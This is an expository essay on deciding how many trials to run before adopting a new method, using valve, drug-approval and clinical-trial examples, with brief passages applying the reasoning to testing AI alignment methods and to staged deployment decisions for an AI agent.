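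Testing the new valve in a real surge risks a failure that a bench test would not. Using it in the first surge reduces the expected number of successful closings by 0.04. If the plant then had to choose a valve permanently, the trial result would raise the expected number by 0.0088 at each later surge, so the plant would need six surges in all for the gains to exceed the initial loss. It needs only three if it can keep monitoring the new valve and remove it at its first failure, because the later surges then serve as further trials.

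### One trial may be worthless when several are not

Suppose an established method has a success rate of s = 0.7, and an adopter has a uniform prior over the new method's success rate, which gives it an expected rate of 0.5. One success would raise that expected rate only to 2/3, so the established method is the better choice whatever the trial's result. If the adopter must make a final choice after one trial, the trial loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 of a success on average and brings no later gain, even if the chosen method will be used a million times.

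Two trials can be worthwhile because two successes raise the expected success rate to 3/4. One possible rule is to try the method up to twice, reverting at the first failure and committing after two successes.

- The first use loses 0.2 of a success on average.
- With probability 1/2 it succeeds, and the adopter tries again. The second use loses 0.7 − 2/3 = 1/30, which contributes 1/60 to the average loss.
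- With probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both uses succeed. The adopter then gains 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05 at each of the remaining N − 2 uses, which contributes (N − 2)/60.

The total expected gain from the two-trial rule is (N − 2)/60 − 13/60, where N is the number of uses. The gain is zero at N = 15, so the rule beats never trying the new method when there are sixteen or more uses. A one-trial rule never does. The first success is not enough to justify adoption, but it is useful because it justifies a second trial.

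A rule that requires three successes does better still and breaks even at N = 11. With twenty uses, the expected gain is 0.083 successes for the two-trial rule, 0.225 for three trials, 0.252 for four and 0.245 for five. The first few trials are therefore worth more together than separately, and after that each extra trial adds less.

Economists have studied this pattern since Radner and Stiglitz published a theorem about it in 1984. Chade and Schlee restate and extend the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001). Under conditions they acknowledge are strong, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If more information is worth something, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity because a graph of value against the amount of information does not bend steadily downwards.

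Suppose an inspector judges the new valve good or poor before the plant's only surge, and is equally likely to be right whether the valve is actually good or poor. The plant's operators put the odds that the valve is good at 3:1 and will fit it only if those odds reach 5:1.

- If the inspector is right 50% of the time, the report is no better than a coin toss.
- At 60%, a favourable report raises the odds to 4.5:1, and the plant keeps the old valve anyway.
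- At 62.5%, a favourable report raises the odds to exactly 5:1.
- At 75%, it raises them to 9:1, and the inspection is worth 0.02 of a closing.
- A perfect inspector is worth 0.06.

The inspection has no value until the inspector's accuracy passes 62.5%, and above that its value rises in a straight line. If every extra point of accuracy cost the same, the plant would buy a perfect inspection when the price was low enough and none otherwise. Chade and Schlee note that, as a general consequence of the theorem, people do not buy small quantities of information, and a slight change in price can make demand jump. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds that bends like the one at 62.5% can recur as information accumulates, one at each point where some result would begin to change what a person does.

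The theorem has exceptions that matter for trials. One is when two options start out equally good. If the plant's odds were already exactly 5:1, the slightest evidence either way would be enough to decide, and an inspector who was right 60% of the time would be worth 0.013 of a closing. Another of Chade and Schlee's examples has a signal that appears only in one state of the world. Seeing it identifies that state, so even a small chance of seeing it can be worth having.

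An X-ray would give this kind of signal if it detected the weak spring in a few poor valves and never flagged a good one. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the new valve is good, so the plant plans to fit it. An X-ray that catches 1% of poor valves prevents 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0004 failures on average, and this benefit grows in proportion to the share of poor valves it catches. If the engineers are only 75% sure, the plant will keep the old valve unless the new one passes a convincing test. The X-ray is then worthless unless it catches at least 40% of poor valves. A test that rarely exposes a flaw is therefore more useful to someone who already plans to adopt a method than to someone who still needs persuading.

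*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) identifies cases in which the first small amount of information has no marginal value for anyone. The condition depends only on the information, not on the decision maker's preferences.

Radner and Stiglitz's theorem applies to information that comes in continuously adjustable amounts, whereas trials come one at a time. Chade and Schlee cite a proof by Moscarini and Smith that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls, but they also give an example in which the value rises at an increasing rate throughout. An adopter therefore cannot conclude from one worthless trial that a series would be worthless, or assume that doubling the number of trials will double their value.

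### Quiet periods and unnoticed failures

A safety method can appear to succeed because nothing tested it. If a new valve is meant to close during a surge and a year passes without one, the valve was never needed. The year would have gone the same way with a good valve or a poor one, so it has a likelihood ratio of one and is no evidence of the valve's quality.

Suppose the plant notices only accidents, keeps no record of pressure, and has a surge in one month out of ten. A good valve gets through a month without an accident with probability 0.998, and a poor one with probability 0.95. Each month without an accident multiplies the odds that the valve is good by 1.05. Twelve such months multiply them by 1.81, slightly less than a single recorded closing would. A manager who counted every month as a successful use would multiply the odds by 1.96 each month, or about 3,200 over the year. With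 a pressure log, the plant can ignore months without a surge and give each surge its full weight as evidence.

Sometimes the hazard arises and the method fails, but no one notices. If operators detect only half of all failures, an apparent success has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.75 = 1.32 instead of 1.96. A detected failure still divides the odds that the valve is good by 25, provided that failures of good and poor valves are equally easy to detect. They may not be, because the engineers' misunderstanding of the pipe might also affect the indicator that reports whether the valve has closed. If the indicator caught every failure of a good valve and none of a poor one, an apparent success would have a ratio of 0.98/1, which is slight evidence that the valve is poor.

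Missed failures also make a trial more harmful, because a flawed method stays in use until someone detects a failure. If operators notice each failure with probability d, a flawed all-or-nothing valve stays in place for about 1/d surges when the horizon is long. The required odds rise by roughly the same factor. With s = 0.9 and ten surges, the threshold for q is 0.47 if operators notice every failure, 0.64 if they notice half and 0.85 if they notice a tenth. If they never notice a failure, the threshold is 0.90, the same as for a single surge.

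An operator may also be unsure whether the valve closed. If the operator is 80% sure that it did, the probability that the valve is good is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, 0.8 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.107, or about 71%. This is lower than the engineers' initial 75% because they had expected the valve to close with probability 0.86 and are now less sure than that. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence of this kind. A person who weighs such evidence this way cannot expect to lose by receiving it for free.

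### Trial conditions unlike those of use

A bench test at low pressure may pass every valve, including those with weak springs. If the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their test is too gentle to expose a poor valve, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.75 = 1.32, the same as when operators miss half of all failures. Repeating the test has limited value because a pressure that is too low will be too low every time. Even a thousand passes cannot raise the odds that a valve is good by more than a factor of two.

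Testing under harsher conditions than normal use can make a pass more informative. Suppose a good valve survives an extreme test 60% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the valve is good by 12, while a failure divides them by only about 2.4. The engineers need to know how performance in the extreme test relates to performance in ordinary surges. The result could mislead them badly if the test damages valves in a way that no surge would.

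Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that its approval trials did not cover, which is called off-label use. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that about half of all use of anticancer chemotherapy drugs is off-label. They also cite a survey of 160 drugs in 2001 in which 73% of off-label mentions by office-based doctors had little or no scientific support. Doctors used the clotting drug recombinant factor VIIa off-label for major bleeding, but some studies found that it increased dangerous clots without significantly reducing deaths.

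Even experience of the same use can mislead if the cases that reach the adopter are unrepresentative. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study by Olson that found higher rates of adverse reactions among drugs sold abroad before they reached the US market, despite their additional record of use. They suggest that companies may take drugs of doubtful safety to other countries first. If so, a foreign record is itself evidence of risk, and an American regulator should weigh that along with the results in the record.

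Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, claim that there may be no way to run a representative trial of an alignment method. The systems that most concern them are more capable than those available for testing, and they fear that a failure in the first real use could be impossible to correct. Trials on weaker systems can still expose some faults. But if these writers are right, a flawed method might pass those trials as easily as a sound one, and a success would have a likelihood ratio close to one.

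### Results that arrive late

A drug may harm patients years after they first take it, and by then many others will have started treatment. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the US Food and Drug Administration approved 548 new drugs between 1975 and 1999. After approval, 45 of them acquired a boxed warning, which is reserved for serious or life-threatening risks, and 16 were withdrawn from the market.

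Let D be the number of uses that pass before the adopter knows the result of the first, with that first use included. If the result is known before the second use, D = 1. Suppose the method is all-or-nothing and the adopter keeps using it while waiting. A sound method gains 1 − s at each of N uses, as before. A flawed one now loses s at each of D uses instead of once. The expected gain is

qN(1 − s) − (1 − q)Ds,

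so the odds must exceed

Ds/(N(1 − s)).

The delay multiplies the required odds by D. A hundred uses with a delay of ten therefore justify no more risk than ten uses with immediate results. If D = N, the result arrives too late to affect any choice, and the condition becomes q > s, the rule for a single use, however large N is.

The adopter can often do better by using the new method once and returning to the established one until the result arrives. A flawed method then loses s only once, while a sound one gains 1 − s at the first use and at the N − D uses after the wait. The odds need only exceed

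s/((1 − s)(N − D + 1)).

The table compares the two plans for s = 0.9 and a hundred uses.

| Uses before the result is known (D) | Threshold for q if the new method stays in use | Threshold for q if the established method returns during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a delay of twenty uses, a method that has an even chance of working would gain 3.6 successes on average if the adopter used it once and waited, but lose 4 if the adopter kept using it during the wait. The first use will show whether the method works, so the other uses during the wait add no information that could change a choice. Each is effectively a one-time decision, and the new method is the better choice only if q is greater than s. The D/N rule therefore matters most when the adopter cannot easily go back to the old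 method during the wait, for example because refitting the old valve would require another long shutdown.

Another way to shorten the wait is to act on an early sign of the eventual result. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that in 2013 the FDA proposed to judge Alzheimer's drugs by small improvements on tests of memory and reasoning, without requiring evidence that patients coped better with daily life. An early sign reduces D but usually has a weaker likelihood ratio. If test scores improve with 80% of the drugs that later help patients in daily life and 40% of those that do not, an improvement only doubles the odds that a drug will help. The regulator would still need the later results to settle the question. A *New York Times* editorial that Viscusi and Zeckhauser quote warned that manufacturers are often slow to carry out required follow-up studies once a drug is on sale.

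## How many trials to run, and whether to adopt in the meantime

When one outcome is weak evidence, an adopter can run several trials before choosing. Each extra trial makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer uses that can benefit from it. In the simplest design, the adopter tries the new method in the first n of N total uses, then uses whichever method looks better for the remaining N − n. This suits an adopter who cannot change course after each outcome, such as a regulator who decides once whether doctors may prescribe a drug.

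Medical statisticians call N the patient horizon, the number of patients the trial's result could help. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* explains the trade-off with two extreme cases. If doctors enroll everyone in a trial and give each treatment to half of them, half the patients get the worse treatment, and the result comes too late to help anyone. If doctors run no trial and guess, each patient again has an even chance of getting the better treatment. The best trial size is therefore in between.

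Anscombe (1963) considered a trial in which patients are treated in pairs, one with each treatment, and everyone else then gets the treatment that looked better. *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments* (Colton, 1963) finds the best trial size by counting only the harm of giving a patient the inferior treatment. *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis* (Cheng, Su and Berry, 2003) shows that the best size grows as the square root of N. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to many other kinds of outcome and measures of benefit.

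### The square-root rule

An adopter who has to run trials loses something in two ways, compared with one who knows p from the start.

- Each trial uses the new method whether or not it is the better one. If this gives up a successes per trial on average, n trials give up an.
- The trials may lead to the wrong choice. After n trials, the estimate of p is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The adopter is likely to choose wrongly only if p is within about that distance of s, and the probability of this is also proportional to 1/√n. A wrong choice then costs roughly 1/√n at each later use. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives an expected loss per use of b/n, where b is a constant, or about bN/n in all.

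The total loss, an + bN/n, is smallest when its two parts are equal, at

n = √(bN/a).

Four times as many uses therefore justify only twice as many trials.

With a uniform prior and s = 0.5, an adopter who knew p would succeed in 62.5% of uses on average, against 50% for the new method, so a = 1/8. The constant b is also 1/8, so the rule becomes n = √N. For a hundred uses, Stallard and colleagues get 10 trials from this approximation and 9 from an exact calculation. The tenth trial is wasted because nine results cannot split evenly between successes and failures, so one more can at most produce a tie, which does not put the other method ahead.

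The table gives exact results for the same prior and value of s.

| Uses (N) | √N | Best number of trials | Expected successes gained over the established method | Gain if the adopter knew p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 29 | 117 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1,225 | 1,250 |

The adopter does not need to run exactly the best number of trials. With a hundred uses, any number of trials from 3 to 19 achieves at least 92% of the greatest possible gain, and a single trial achieves 80%. Stallard and colleagues find the same in a much larger example, vaccinating Navajo children against Haemophilus influenzae type b, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. In the best trial for a population of 108,000 children, 3,162 get the vaccine and 1,585 get a placebo. The square-root formula gives 3,524 and 2,089 instead, which would raise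 the expected number of infections over twenty years from 416.9 to 417.4.

The formula for b is s(1 − s)/2 times the prior's density at s. That density measures how likely the two methods are to be nearly equally reliable. For a uniform prior, the best number of trials is n = √(N(1 − s)/s), which is a third of √N if the established method works 90% of the time.

At N = 100, the square-root rule gives three trials, which would not be worth running. Even three successes would raise the new method's expected success rate only to 0.8, so the adopter would go back to the established method whatever happened. A fixed set of trials is worth running in this case only if there are about 2,200 uses or more. The square-root rule gives the trial size when N is large, but an adopter still has to check that running the trial is better than running none.

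Stallard and colleagues' derivation also depends on several assumptions.

- The adopter knows N. If later uses instead lose weight at a constant rate, the expected number of uses takes the place of N, as it did for break-even values.
- The adopter has a prior. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) does without one and asks which trial sizes an adopter can rule out whatever the true effect.
- All the results come in before the remaining uses begin, and everyone then uses the chosen method for good.
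- A use inside the trial is worth no more than a use outside it with the better method. Otherwise, the trial should never end.
- The benefit to later patients depends only on how well the treatment works. In practice, it may also depend on whether the results are strong enough to convince a regulator.

Statisticians usually size a clinical trial by choosing an error rate they will accept and the smallest improvement they want to detect. They don't take into account the size of the patient population, N. Stallard and colleagues calculate how large a population would justify a trial of the resulting size. In an example that includes the costs of the trial and of later treatment, detecting an improvement from 20% to 35% takes 111 patients, which is the best trial size for a population of about 3,000. Detecting an improvement from 20% to 25.6% takes 704 patients, which would suit a population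 of just over 100,000. A conventional trial can therefore be far too large for a rare disease.

*Test & Roll* (2018) finds the same square-root relationship for A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something like a web page on some of its customers before choosing one for the rest. The most profitable tests are often much smaller than standard formulas recommend.

### When the best trial is no trial

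Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, apply this approach to severe hemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder that damages the joints. They compare a preventive treatment tailored to each patient with treating bleeds as they happen. With their main figures, a trial is worthwhile only if the population exceeds about 3,000 patients. In a smaller population, regulators should approve the preventive treatment on the existing evidence alone.

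The existing evidence came from only 24 patients on the preventive treatment and 29 on the other. Joints stayed free of damage in 79% of the first group and 55% of the second. Pearce and colleagues value a patient without joint damage at $400,000, so the expected benefit of the preventive treatment is $96,000 per patient. It costs $61,032 more than the other treatment, so it starts with an expected advantage of about $35,000. According to the prior, there is a 76% chance that it is worth its cost.

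Three assumptions make a trial unattractive in a small population.

- Because the new treatment already looks better on average, patients lose by waiting for it.
- Only a fifth of new patients join the trial. While doctors recruit 46 patients, another 184 outside the trial get the old treatment, as do half of those inside it.
- A trial has a fixed cost of $1 million, however few patients could benefit from its result.

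For the 4,000 patients expected over twenty years, the best trial enrolls 46 and has an expected value of $141 million. Approving the treatment immediately would be worth 4,000 × $34,968, or about $140 million. A conventional trial would need 268 patients and be worth $109 million, much less than immediate approval. It would use up 1,340 of the 4,000 patients while recruiting, and its strict standard of evidence would often lead regulators to reject a treatment that is probably worth having.

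The figure of 3,000 depends heavily on the cost of treatment. If the new treatment cost nothing extra, its expected advantage would be so large that a trial would be worthwhile only above 390,000 patients. If its extra cost equaled its expected benefit, the cut-off would fall to 200. At a cost of $120,819, the cut-off would be 640, and regulators with fewer patients than that should keep the old treatment without a trial. A small population is therefore a reason to act on what the adopter already believes, whether that belief supports the new method or the old one. This is risky if the prior is too optimistic. Pearce and colleagues warn that anyone who finds the no-trial answer unacceptable should recheck the prior and the values they assigned to costs and benefits.

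The model also leaves out what doctors would learn after approval. If they would notice that the new treatment was failing and could switch back, approving it without a trial would be safer than the model implies.

### Fixed trials and trials reviewed after each outcome

A plant that has planned nine trials can stop early. With a uniform prior, s = 0.5 and a hundred uses, it should adopt the new method if at least five of the nine trials succeed. After a fifth failure, five successes are no longer possible. Returning to the old method immediately leads to the same final choice as finishing the trials, but avoids further use of a method that now looks worse. This raises the expected gain from 10.3 successes to 10.7.

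Reviewing each outcome is worth much more when the new method starts well behind. With a uniform prior and s = 0.9 again, suppose the adopter drops the new method at its first failure and adopts it for good after 17 successes in a row. The new method succeeds about half the time on its first use, so most unsuccessful trials end quickly. This rule is worthwhile from about 250 uses, compared with 2,200 for the best fixed trial. A fixed set of twelve trials loses 4.8 successes on average before the adopter can choose, while the sequential rule loses only 0.6.

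Lai, Levin and colleagues (1980), in *Sequential medical trials*, compared three rules for stopping a trial as results came in. They used simulations for small patient horizons and mathematics for large ones. The three rules performed about equally well, and all were "markedly superior to any fixed sample size procedure".

*Test & Roll*, however, finds little to gain from continuous adjustment in marketing. One fixed test of the right size earned nearly as much profit as Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method that shifts customers towards the better version as results arrive. This is probably because two versions of a web page start out about level, so a company loses little by showing some customers the worse one. A fixed test is also simpler to run, and everyone knows when the decision will come. But it would lose much more when testing a safety method that starts with an expected success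 rate of 0.5, against 0.9 for the alternative.

An adopter who cannot review every outcome may still be able to review once or twice. Cheng and colleagues find that if a trial with one known treatment has three stages instead of two, the best size for the first stage grows as the cube root of the number of patients instead of the square root. For a million patients, the cube root is 100 and the square root is 1,000, although the actual sizes also depend on the prior. The first stage can be smaller because a second one follows before the final choice.

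Late results remove much of this advantage. If the first outcome arrives only after the last trial has begun, a sequential rule has no results to use, and the number of trials is in effect fixed in advance. *Value-based clinical trials* (Alban, Chick and Forster, 2023) includes this delay in its model and lets the trial's managers choose how quickly to recruit as well as how long to continue. Faster recruitment can cost more, but fewer patients fall ill before the decision. In the hemophilia example, recruiting half of all new patients instead of a fifth would fill a 46-patient trial from the first 92 cases instead of the first 230.

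These methods have had little effect on practice. Stallard and colleagues write that trial designers have very rarely used the patient horizon to set a trial's size, and Alban and colleagues know of no trial designed with their kind of model.

### Adopting while the study continues

An adopter can use a method widely before a study of it is complete. *Expected Value of Information and Decision Making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007), a paper on health technology assessment, compares three options for a treatment with a positive but uncertain expected benefit. The blog Healthcare Economist summarizes the paper.

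- **Adopt now.** This is best when there is little doubt about the benefit and going back would be expensive.
- **Adopt and run a trial.** This is best when going back would cost little compared with the harm of continuing to use a bad treatment.
- **Delay and run a trial.** This is best when there is serious doubt, patients lose little by waiting and results will come quickly.

The cost of going back includes useless equipment and training, and the effort of telling doctors and the public that the advice has changed.

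Suppose a gas company with many pipes faces the same choice about the valve that closes in either 98% or 50% of surges, and expects 1,000 surges in all. A study of a few valves will show whether the design is good by the time 100 surges have passed, and will cost as much as five closings are worth. If the company has already fitted the new valve everywhere, removing it will cost the equivalent of another 20. The table shows each option's expected gain over keeping the old valve, in closings.

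| Probability that the valve is good | Adopt now, no study | Adopt and study | Delay and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −40.0 | 40.0 | **49.0** |
| 90% | 32.0 | **61.0** | 59.8 |
| 99% | **75.2** | 73.6 | 66.3 |

The study is well worth its cost at 75% and 90%, because it would keep the company from using a poor valve in the last 900 surges. At 99%, that outcome is too unlikely to justify the study.

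If the company runs the study, it should adopt the valve in the meantime only if the expected gain during the wait exceeds the expected cost of removal. At 90%, the new valve gains an average of 0.032 closings per surge, or 3.2 over the wait. The expected cost of removal is 10% of 20, or 2, so adopting first is slightly better. If removal cost 40, waiting would be better. At 75%, the new valve is worse than the old one on average, so the company should wait even if removal is free.

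The middle option also depends on someone completing the study and acting on it. If the company adopts the valve at 90% and then neglects the study, its expected gain is only 32, about half what it could expect from waiting. A regulator who doubts that a manufacturer will finish a promised study therefore has a reason to ask for the results before approval.

### How strong the evidence should be

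After a trial, the adopter has to decide how good the results must be. A regulator usually applies a significance test, which limits the chance of approving a drug that is no better than the standard treatment. The limit is usually 2.5%, whatever the disease, a value that Pearce and colleagues describe as conventional but arbitrary.

Decision analysis sets the limit according to the harm from each mistake. Approving a bad drug exposes patients to its side effects, while rejecting a good one deprives them of its benefits. As with a single use, approval requires the odds that the drug is good to exceed the first harm divided by the second. Patients with a rapidly fatal disease and no effective treatment have a lot to lose from a wrong rejection, so the required odds are lower for them.

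Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in the working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated standards for different cancers in this way. Pearce and colleagues report that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, one of the deadliest, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is usually less severe. By this calculation, the customary 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer.

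With a limit of 27.9%, more than a quarter of drugs with no benefit would pass. That is tolerable only if their side effects are mild compared with what patients would lose if a good drug failed the test. The limit also depends on companies submitting the same mix of drugs as before. If they responded to a lenient standard by submitting more weak drugs, the prior probability that a drug works would fall, and the standard would have to become stricter.

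In Pearce and colleagues' model, the best limit is 35.6% for a population of 4,000 patients, and it falls as the population grows. A larger population justifies a larger trial, so regulators can ask for stronger evidence without rejecting as many good treatments. This holds only if treating future patients has some cost or does some harm, because approving a free and harmless treatment that is no better than the old one does no damage.

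The square-root example also uses a very lenient standard. With a uniform prior, s = 0.5 and nine trials, an adopter would have a 50% chance of adopting a method whose true success rate was exactly 0.5. That error rate is far too high by the usual standard, but the mistake would do no harm because the two methods would work equally well. If the new method is more expensive or has side effects, the adopter should count those as losses, which raises the required number of successes.

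When testing has two stages, the first can have a much weaker standard than the second. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* calculates the best design for a diabetes program in which a small pilot trial decides whether a larger one goes ahead. In that design, an ineffective treatment has a 39% chance of passing the pilot and a 4.1% chance of passing the main trial. If the two results are independent, the chance that it passes both is about 1.6%. The pilot can be lenient because the main trial can still catch an ineffective treatment that passes, whereas a good treatment that fails the pilot is not tested again.

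In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to an imaginary company that makes robots to work beside people. The company wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The team playing the company's staff first considered whether to deploy the agent, but could not make a sound safety argument for doing so. They changed the question to whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, and left deployment to a later review. The company can reverse a decision to stop this work, and continuing puts no one at risk from the agent's code. But continuing costs money, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare that cost with the expected benefit of using the agent. Without that comparison, the company cannot tell whether the extra stage is worth paying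 for. It would also have to be willing to refuse deployment at the later review, since otherwise the new evidence could not change what it does.

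## Methods whose failures must be very rare

Ten surges are usually enough to tell a valve that closes 98% of the time from one that closes half the time, but many protective devices have to be far more reliable than either. If a burst pipe could kill everyone on the site, the plant's operators might require a valve that fails to close in no more than one surge in 10,000. When a device fails as the hazard arises, engineers call it a failure on demand. The failure rate, f = 1 − p, is the probability of such a failure in any one use.

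### Failure-free testing

Engineers usually support a claim about a very low failure rate with a long run of trials in which nothing fails. If the trials are independent, a method with failure rate f gets through n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below f, n must be large enough that a method with a rate of f would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

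(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is about −f, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/f.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

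At one surge a month, the plant would take about 2,500 years to have 29,956 surges. A test bench that produced a realistic surge every ten minutes would reach that number in seven months, but would take 57 years to support a claim of one failure in a million surges.

A pass at 95% confidence means that an inadequate valve would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that this valve is adequate may not be 95%, and the engineers still need a prior to work it out. The test also rejects many good valves. A valve that fails in 1 surge in 20,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. If the engineers plan from the start to allow one failure, they need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

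Civil aviation has a much stricter target. Its rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that no one expects any in the whole life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

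In 1993, Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) and Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*) argued that no one could show, before software enters service, that its failures will be very rare. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini summarize the argument in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). Software fails because of faults in its design, so a program without faults would never fail. But developers could not convincingly show that a complex program had no faults, and showing that the remaining faults cause disasters rarely enough would take an infeasible amount of testing. A program could therefore be less reliable than required and still pass every test that developers could practically run.

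Littlewood and Strigini proposed combining test results with what engineers already know, such as how carefully the developers worked and what their checks found. Strigini (2021) gives the same advice for road vehicles but warns that "even then, it may be very hard".

According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed good practice, without requiring statistical evidence that design faults are rare enough. The UK's nuclear regulator requires both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can do so because each protection system in a nuclear plant is one of several layers and has a less demanding reliability target. At the Sizewell B power station, the targets were one failure in 1,000 demands for the main, software-based system and one in 10,000 for a hardwired backup.

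If those two systems failed independently, they would fail together only once in ten million demands. But engineers who misunderstood the reactor might have made the same mistake in both, and testing each system separately would not show how often they fail on the same demand.

### Why a longer horizon needs a longer record

In the earlier examples, a long horizon made a doubtful valve more worth trying, because the plant could go back after a failure and would benefit for years from a success. But a long horizon also makes it less likely that no surge at all will end in failure, because every extra surge is another chance for one.

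Under a uniform prior, the probability that the first k uses all succeed is the average of pᵏ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(k + 1). The probability that the first k + m uses all succeed is 1/(k + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next m uses all succeed after a run of k successes:

(k + 1)/(k + m + 1).

After one success, the probability that the next 100 uses will all succeed is therefore 2/102, or about 2%.

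| Successes so far | Next use succeeds | Next 10 all succeed | Next 100 all succeed | Next 1,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If a method has been used any number of times without a failure, the odds are only about even that it will get through the same number of uses again. For a 95% chance of no failures, the record has to cover about 19 times as many uses as are planned, and for a 99% chance, about 99 times as many.

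One success can still be a good reason to continue a trial, because it raises the expected number of successes in the next 100 uses from 50 to 67. That may appeal to an adopter who can tolerate failures, but one who cannot tolerate even a single failure should consider the 2% chance that all 100 uses succeed.

These figures also depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that the valve will never fail, and otherwise consider every success rate equally likely. One success then gives a 67% chance that the next 100 uses will all succeed, instead of 2%. Early successes quickly rule out very poor designs, leaving mostly the possibility that the valve will never fail. But a prediction about many uses depends largely on how much probability the engineers gave that possibility before the trial.

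### Predictions from the worst defensible prior

Engineers rarely have grounds for a complete prior. From their analysis of the design, they may be able to defend a statement like "we are 90% sure that the valve fails in at most one surge in 10,000", but have no idea how to divide the 90% among lower failure rates or the other 10% among higher ones. Filling the gaps with a convenient formula can greatly affect the answer, even if no one has a reason to believe the formula.

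Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs that the engineers can defend. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out its steps, which the plant could follow like this:

1. Choose the prediction that matters, for example the probability that the valve will close in each of the next 100 surges.
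2. Write down how probable the observed record is at each failure rate. For k closings and no failures, it is (1 − f)ᵏ.
3. State the beliefs that the evidence supports. Here, there is a 90% probability that f is at most 0.0001.
4. Consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
5. Update each of them with the record, and report the lowest prediction that any of them gives.

The fourth step involves infinitely many priors, but the search is simpler than it sounds. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve it for any number of ranges of failure rates, with or without failures in the record. They show that the worst prior puts all of each range's probability at a single failure rate. With two ranges, the engineers need to find only two values, x₁ in the favorable range and x₂ in the doubtful one,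 that minimize

[0.9(1 − x₁)ᵏ⁺ᵐ + 0.1(1 − x₂)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9(1 − x₁)ᵏ + 0.1(1 − x₂)ᵏ].

Suppose the valve has closed in 100 surges and the engineers want a prediction for the next 100, so k = m = 100. The worst value for x₁ is 0.0001, the highest rate in its range. The worst value for x₂ lies between the extremes. A valve that always failed could not have produced the record, so putting the 10% there would do no harm to the prediction. A valve only slightly worse than one failure in 10,000 would probably get through the next 100 surges as well. The most damaging possibility is a valve just good enough to have survived so far and bad enough to fail soon, with a failure rate of about 1 in 138. The prediction is then

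(0.882 + 0.023)/(0.891 + 0.048) = 0.964.

The engineers can therefore put the probability of 100 more closings without a failure at 96.4% or higher, however their beliefs are distributed within the two ranges. If they had spread the doubtful 10% evenly over all the higher failure rates and left the rest at 0.0001, they would have reported 99.0%. That assumption, which they could not defend, would have cut the estimated chance of a failure from 3.6% to 1.0%.

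The table shows how the lowest prediction changes as the record grows.

| Closings so far, with no failures | Worst failure rate for the doubtful 10% | Lowest probability that the next 100 surges all end in a closing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 1 in 41 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 1 in 138 | 0.964 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 920 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.9897 |

The last column never exceeds 0.9900, the probability that a valve with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 closes 100 times in a row. The engineers never claimed that the failure rate might be lower, so no number of successes can raise the worst case above 0.9900.

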